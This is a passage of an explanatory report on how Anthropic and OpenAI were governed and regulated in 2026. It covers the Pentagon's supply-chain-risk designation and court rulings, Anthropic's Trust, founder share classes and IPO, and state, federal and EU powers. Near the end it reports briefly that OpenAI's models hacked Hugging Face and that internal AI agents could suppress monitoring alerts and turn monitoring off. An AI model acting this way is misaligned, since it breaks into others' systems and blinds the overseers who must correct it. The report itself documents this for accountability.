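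The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He was right, because Lin's rulings in the California litigation did not affect the designation under Section 4713.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

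On 25 September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority thought the department could reasonably make "a clean break" instead of checking every contractor's use of Claude.

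The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It also thought the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later saw the department's evidence, responded to it and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception, because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not intended to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

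Her reading seems more natural for a law about threats to supply chains. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, that training could make almost any developer a risk if the department wanted the refusals removed. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Katsas's best answer is that the statute says "any person", where the older law says "adversary".

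The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The courts disagree more seriously about motive, since both examined decisions Hegseth made in the same week, largely because of the same memo. The majority's explanation is plausible for the decision to stop using Claude in military systems, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, which looks much more like punishment.

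On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse noted that in three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

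### Who should limit military uses of AI

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. If a few companies make all the best models and each forbids the same use, they could block something that elected officials have approved. Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will be available. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, they would have had to phone a company for permission in an emergency, and the department had good reason to reject that.

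Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. This is reasonable, but Anthropic had already offered to give up the work and help the department replace it.

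Anthropic also agreed that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell. Its supporters in court included former judges, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. Several trade groups feared that their members could face the same treatment. One of them, CCIA, later warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain of their position.

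The phrase "all lawful uses" also makes the department's position sound more democratic than it was. Congress may never have considered a kind of surveillance that only AI makes practical, and until it did, the department's own lawyers would decide whether that surveillance was legal. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it at the time, though it might have wanted those uses later.

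The argument for elected control justifies the department's refusal to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but not punishing Anthropic for offering those terms or defending them in public. A law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would address the democratic objection better than a contract written by either side.

### The power of a government customer

Losing the government as a customer would not by itself have hurt Anthropic much. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company expected the full set of restrictions to cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times as much. The government's power came mostly from its influence over other customers, because companies with military contracts had to choose between those contracts and Claude.

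Within a month, Lin removed part of that threat by blocking Hegseth's broadest ban. The D.C. Circuit left a narrower ban in place, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Even before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the department planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

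The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model offered to selected users for defending computer systems. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using it. Anthropic had some bargaining power because the government could not easily do without the best model for a task.

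Anthropic kept its two limits, but it could afford to lose the business and fight in two courts at once. A smaller company might have given in before a judge could intervene. Other suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and if they quietly accept the government's terms, the public may never learn which limits they gave up.

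## 2024 to November 2026: Anthropic's Trust gains a board majority and the company goes public

When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms in February 2026, the Trust had not yet elected a majority of the company's board. It gained one on 14 April, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They had then chosen four of the seven directors. By the end of May one of the four had resigned, leaving the Trust without a majority.

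### The Trust's directors and trustees

Jay Kreps was the first of the four directors chosen by the trustees, in May 2024. They then chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, in February 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had elected Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination. Investors had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

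Kreps stepped down in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and Anthropic named no successor when it announced its stock market listing in November. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly between the two groups.

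No such split is publicly known, and the trustees could have filled the seat themselves. It may be hard to find a good director with no ties to Anthropic's competitors or customers. But the seat was empty for more than four months, and the timing was bad for the Trust because Anthropic was preparing to give its founders new voting powers.

The trustees have changed almost completely too. Of the five people Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving when the company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Three others had joined him by then:

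- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research group
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

The fifth seat on the Trust had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

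Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. Cuéllar's move shows a gap in that independence, because a trustee who might want a well-paid job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before taking a job there would solve most of the problem.

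Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees know a great deal about global health, defence, economics and physics, but none is known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit its main job of choosing directors, which doesn't require the ability to evaluate a model. But Paul Christiano, who has that ability, left the Trust in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

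### The listing and the five classes of shares

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

The public could buy only one of the company's five classes of shares. The table draws on the prospectus and Lichtenberg's account of it.

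| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total while the Class F share exists | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
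| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but their Class N shares don't let them vote for directors. The new shares that Google and the six other partners bought in November carry no votes either, and amount to less than 2% of the company. These partners' influence comes mostly from the computing power and money they can supply.

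A Class N share turns into a Class A share if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold its stake to a pension fund, for example, the fund would get votes that Google never had. This would reduce the voting power of other Class A holders, since all Class A shares together can carry at most 49.9% of the vote. The founders would still have 50.1%.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund is separate from the Trust, and Anthropic says the fund will mostly donate to charitable organisations. Its shares give charities and the public no votes.

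Under the new structure, the Trust elects four of the seven directors. Holders of Class A and Class F shares vote together on the other three, so the founders can fill those seats. Dario Amodei holds one, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, holds another. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

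### The founders' company

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company that the prospectus calls Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark.

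Ben Mann also helped start Anthropic, but he is not on that list and has no vote in Founder LLC. The company told Dina (2026) that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2%, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public. Lichtenberg's figure of about 240 million Class A shares for each founder implies a stake of around 1.4%. The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic.

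The founders' voting power doesn't depend on those shares, so they can sell them or give them away without losing control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg points out that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F vote. Anthropic also can't dilute that vote by issuing more stock.

It also weakens the link between a founder's votes and financial stake. A founder who had sold nearly all their shares could still vote for a decision that ruined the company, and would lose much less than the other shareholders. For now, the founders still have a lot of money at stake. At $83 a share, 240 million shares are worth almost $20 billion, and the 20% a founder keeps after honouring the pledge is worth about $4 billion.

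A majority of the members decides how Founder LLC votes. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining members keep the full 50.1% of the general vote, so if four founders left, any two of the other three could direct it.

After the Class F share disappears, Class A holders would decide who fills the three seats that the Trust doesn't control, but not all at once. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that the board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Most large American companies have abandoned this arrangement this century because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. The Trust would still elect the other four directors, which is why Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have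 left.

### The employee vote

Anthropic writes on the cover of its prospectus that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors. The exception is that when the Trust chooses or removes a director whom the prospectus calls "designated", the board's nominating committee can refer the decision to a vote of the employees who hold Class E shares.

Employees cannot begin this process themselves, so it matters who sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a listed company's board nominees. Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. She therefore helps decide whether employees get to vote on the Trust's decisions.

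Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. One protected seat could be enough, because the Trust has a majority of only one on a full board. If one of its four directors sided with the three elected by the founders, and the employees voted to keep that director, the Trust would be outvoted four to three by directors it could not remove. If the employees instead turned down the Trust's choice for an empty seat, the board could be deadlocked three to three.

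There are good reasons to give employees a role. They know more about Anthropic's models than almost anyone outside the company, and many joined because they care about safety. They would probably notice if the trustees appointed somebody incompetent or hostile to the mission. They can also already influence the company by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they got a board decision reversed, and a vote is a more orderly way to find out what employees want.

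But employees also have the most to lose from a long halt. Safety researchers might support a director who wanted to delay a profitable model, while everyone whose shares would fall might object. Employees also work for the founders, who can speak to them every day, while most employees have probably never met a trustee. If the Trust removed a director for being too close to the chief executive, employees would partly be voting on whether they had confidence in the chief executive.

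### Four disputes

Suppose the public shareholders want Anthropic to publish a yearly report on how its models affect jobs, and the founders don't. The proposal would fail even if every other Class A holder supported it. The founders have 50.1% of the votes through the Class F share and some of the remaining 49.9% through their own Class A shares, so they would win by at least about 55% to 45%. As Wise (2026) says in *Anthropic IPO Live*, nobody can outvote them on such matters.

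The defeated shareholders could sell their stock, which would make raising money later more expensive for Anthropic. They could also sue if they thought the directors had failed to balance the company's duties. The founders' victory would not affect the Trust's seats, since the Class F share has no vote on them. The founders also could not change the charter without the board.

If four founders want to elect one candidate to the board and three want another, the four direct the whole 50.1%. The founders can deadlock only if someone abstains or departs, which could leave three against three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Class F votes then generally follow the split among Class A holders. If Class A holders favour the first candidate by 70% to 30%, the founders' votes divide the same way, and that candidate wins by 70% to 30%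 overall.

So the public decides only when the founders can't reach a decision. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private, because they could lose the vote if they disagree publicly. It also gives an unhappy founder some bargaining power when the group is evenly split, because withholding one vote could let the public decide.

If the trustees voted to remove a designated director, the nominating committee would choose whether to involve the employees. The director would stay only if the committee involved them and they disagreed with the Trust. In that case, the trustees could still replace any of their directors who were not designated, but replacing people who already agreed with them would not win back the majority, so they would have to persuade the designated director or the staff.

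A board usually appoints its own committees, so the Trust's directors might try to change the nominating committee before it acted. That would be a much more open fight than any Anthropic has had so far, and the director in question could cast the deciding vote on the change.

The hardest dispute would be over the chief executive. The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei or appoint his successor. The board can, normally by majority vote, and the four directors elected by the Trust are a majority of a full board. If they refused to dismiss him, the trustees could replace them, subject to the employee vote. The founders could not use the Class F share to protect Amodei, because it gives them no power to remove the Trust's directors.

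With Kreps's seat empty, a three-to-three vote would not dismiss Amodei, because the motion would need a majority. He wouldn't have to break the tie in his own favour, which the conflict-of-interest rule would probably prevent anyway. The trustees would have to fill the seat first, and doing so in the middle of a dispute would warn everyone that a dismissal vote was coming.

If the Trust's directors succeeded, the other founders might leave and take much of the staff with them. Anthropic's competitors would gladly hire them, or investors would back a new company, so they would not need Microsoft to offer them jobs. The trustees would then control a company that had lost many of the people who made it valuable. If the trustees had first won an employee vote over a designated director, they would at least know that many employees were on their side.

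If the founders wanted a new chief executive and the Trust didn't, they would need the support of one of the Trust's four directors, because they elect only three. Neither side can easily impose a chief executive on the other, which probably favours whoever already has the job.

### Changing or ending the Trust

Now that the trustees have the right to elect most of the board, two of the three original ways to change the Trust remain. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change, or a large enough majority of shareholders can make one without the trustees.

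The certificate of incorporation also protects the Trust. Before the listing, according to loops, converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure still takes substantial agreement among several parties.

The founders' new power changes who could form a majority against the Trust. In any general shareholder vote that includes the Class F share, outside investors have at most 49.9%, so they cannot reach even a simple majority by themselves. This protects the trustees from profit-minded investors acting alone, but it protects them less if the founders also oppose them, perhaps because the trustees want to stop a very valuable model that the founders consider safe.

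Jesse Fried and Noam Reiter had preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's partly because a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. If the founders can block such a vote, investors have less protection than Fried and Reiter assumed. People who worry mainly about safety may welcome this, as long as they trust the founders.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else will hold the Class T share, saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that even if the new holder is not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Those provisions would be a weak replacement for the Trust, since they only require directors to balance the public's interests against profit, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

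The trust agreement is now public, so outsiders can check future changes against its terms, which they could not do in 2024. loops had also asked for the Trust's voting agreement, but such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Stokel-Walker asked Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Frazier said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the prospectus that neither the Trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz had suggested a broader role four days before the filing, describing the Trust as able to block important decisions.

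Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. They must send their decision and the report behind it to the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as responsible scaling officer that month. Both belong to Founder LLC, as does Dario Amodei. So although the Trust is independent of the founders, the policy let two founders make the decision the Trust might want to question.

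The Trust has since gained more ways to find out whether those decisions are sound. By mid-2026 it received regular safety briefings, could ask for outside experts to review the company's risk reports, and could approve the choice of reviewers. These rights make the trustees somewhat less dependent on Anthropic for information. An outside reviewer can point out a problem that the company's staff missed or played down, and the trustees don't need to be technical experts to take a bad review seriously.

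Suppose Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, is about to release a legal and profitable model that criminals might use to attack hospitals. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it and inform the board and the Trust. A worried director could raise this with the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. A majority of the full board could order the company to wait.

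If the board refused, the trustees could advise against the release and then replace their directors, but the model might already be available unless they acted within days. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California's attorney general has with the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI has two formal advantages in such a case, because its charity's committee could halt the release and its directors could consider only the mission. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the hospitals' safety against shareholders' returns, although the law would let them put the hospitals first. But trustees who don't run Anthropic choose most of its board, while nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to oversee.

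The Trust is not known to have removed a director or stopped a release. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, which is evidence of caution within the company, but there is no public sign that the trustees or the board asked for the restriction.

### Whether the founders should have this power

Anthropic argues that people who have spent years on its mission should be able to protect it from the stock market. The founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft of the prospectus quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The company warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

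There is some evidence for this view. The seven had stayed together for more than five years, and Anthropic had recently risked billions of dollars by refusing the Department of War's terms. Investors who could elect the board might have forced the company to accept them. A company controlled by seven people is also less likely to follow one person's bad judgement than a company controlled by a single founder, though two of the seven are siblings and all have worked together for years.

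One danger of founder control is that founders can ignore shareholders who warn about harm rather than ask for more profit. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta's stock but holds about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. The Jerusalem Post reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

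Anthropic differs from Meta because the Trust, rather than the founders, chooses most of the board. In that respect it is closer to The New York Times Company, where a family trust holds nearly all of a special class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors. Ordinary shareholders elect the other 30% by themselves. Anthropic's public shareholders can't elect any directors by themselves, because the founders' 50.1% counts in the election for every seat the Trust doesn't fill. The family also owns a valuable stake in the newspaper, while Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price.

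Frazier called Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the Trust's independence. Most of those trustees have since left, but trustees choose their own successors, so the founders' early influence may last.

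Experts interviewed by the Associated Press were more concerned about what the company's leaders are supposed to achieve. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the agency's report carried by ABC News, found that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their own restrictions.

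Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the agency that the legal form would help most in a takeover. He said Twitter's directors could not refuse Elon Musk's high bid just because they thought Musk would be bad for public debate. Anthropic's directors could turn down a bid for a reason like that. In practice the founders could also vote down a merger, so the company has two defences against a buyer who wants to abandon its mission, but neither helps if the people already in charge abandon it.

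After Altman's dismissal, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita had written that internal rules can do little against a strong profit motive. In November he discussed the prospectus with Frazier on a podcast. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) considers what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in "stark tension with profit". By the standard of Tallarita's earlier article, Anthropic has fixed only part of the problem. It has protected its leaders from shareholders, but not from competitors, suppliers or their own need for money.

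Mowshowitz estimated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. The listing and the private sale brought in about $118 billion more, but the total would still cover less than a third of the commitments, so the company has to earn or raise the rest. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to build better AI.

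Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's views on either, because lawyers write it to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, and a company that promised to give up profits might be sued if it didn't. But Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are real, and they would put pressure on any chief executive, whether chosen by the founders or the trustees.

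## 2025 to December 2026: what governments can order the two companies to do

In December 2026, many governments could make OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents or pay for harm, but few could block a model and none could appoint a director.

| Power | Who holds it | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | California, the European Union, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, with New York and Illinois joining in January 2027 | SB 53, the EU's AI Act, consumer protection law, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
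| Punish after harm | The same governments, through fines and lawsuits | The same laws, plus public nuisance law |
| Block a model | The EU within its own market, the US Commerce Department in some cases, and courts | The AI Act, export control law and court orders |
| Choose who runs the company | No government, though courts can remove people in a few circumstances | Charity law for the OpenAI Foundation, securities law for listed companies |

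### What the companies must disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

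Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. The law lets the state fine a company for breaking that framework, but doesn't let officials order the company to write a stricter one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold but a much shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, from 2028, will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first for a state law. An auditor can check whether a company's account of its safety work is true, while California officials mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

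*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of the report's 13 authors is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic, which the law regulates.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

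The US government gets some of its information by agreement. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a commitment with President Trump to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The White House called it "morally binding", judging by the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set deadlines for the commitment. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that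 calls the accord nonbinding.

Missing these deadlines would therefore not in itself break any law. But if a company had told customers that outsiders were auditing its models when they weren't, the FTC could call that deceptive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force.

### Fines and lawsuits

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year. At $20 billion, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

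The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI the maximum would be at least $600 million. A company might accept a $1 million fine to release a model early, but it would have to consider a $600 million fine more carefully. The state laws probably matter more for the evidence they produce, which prosecutors, investors and journalists can use, than for their fines.

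Ordinary consumer protection law could cost the companies more than any of these AI laws. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, health data, and the treatment of children and older people (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

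An investigation of this kind can end without action, in separate lawsuits or in one settlement with many states. A group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. By mid-November at least eight states had sued. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The states still have to prove their claims, but Meta's agreement in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety suggests how much such claims can cost.

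California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

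On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. He also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety and security, and calls its conduct a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the whole community's rights. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

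OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that AI agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Companies may disclose less if governments use their disclosures to sue them, which is a good reason to make such reports compulsory.

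The nuisance claim is ambitious because the known victim of the July attack was one company, while a public nuisance has to affect the community. But California courts have stretched the doctrine before, when they held former makers of lead paint responsible for the hazard in people's homes. If Bonta wins, a judge could control how OpenAI develops and tests its models in more detail than SB 53 does.

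Bonta also supervises the OpenAI Foundation under the conditions he agreed with it in 2025. He has no charity to supervise at Anthropic, but he could bring a similar case against it because nuisance and deception law applies to any business.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC is the only investigator known to be pursuing both companies over their safety incidents. On 14 October it sent each of them a civil investigative demand (a kind of subpoena) of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives.

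FTC investigations often end in a settlement that binds a company for 20 years and may require regular outside audits. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice but can seek large penalties if the company later breaks an order. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

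Anthropic had also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The Department of War had already designated it a supply-chain risk, so the fear was reasonable. However, OpenAI received the same demand for documents, and an FTC spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

### How the government took two models offline

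On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours the company switched off both models for everyone.

Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter, which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office published in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A few trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls four days later. By then, Anthropic had lost 18 days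 of business from Fable 5 without a public hearing or a published standard.

Export control law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and the order didn't forbid Americans to use the models. It became a complete ban only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company that verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order, although it would lose its foreign sales and perhaps the help of some of its researchers.

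The order also seems to have influenced OpenAI. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and the administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary "in name only" after what happened to Anthropic. It points out that Trump's own executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary review of new models, said it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

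The think tank's description is fair, though it is a persistent critic of Trump. A company that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's best model will find it hard to refuse a request. The administration also finished its framework for these reviews in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but it worries that a president could secretly use the same power to favour a political ally or a company in which his family has invested.

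The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model within the EU if the model does not meet the AI Act's requirements or poses a serious systemic risk. The company could still sell the model outside the EU and use it internally in California.

### The bills in Congress

The three main federal proposals would replace these improvised methods with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026, when none was law. Anthropic had by then circulated its own, weaker draft.

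| Proposal | Status | Could the government stop a release? | Who tests the models? | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
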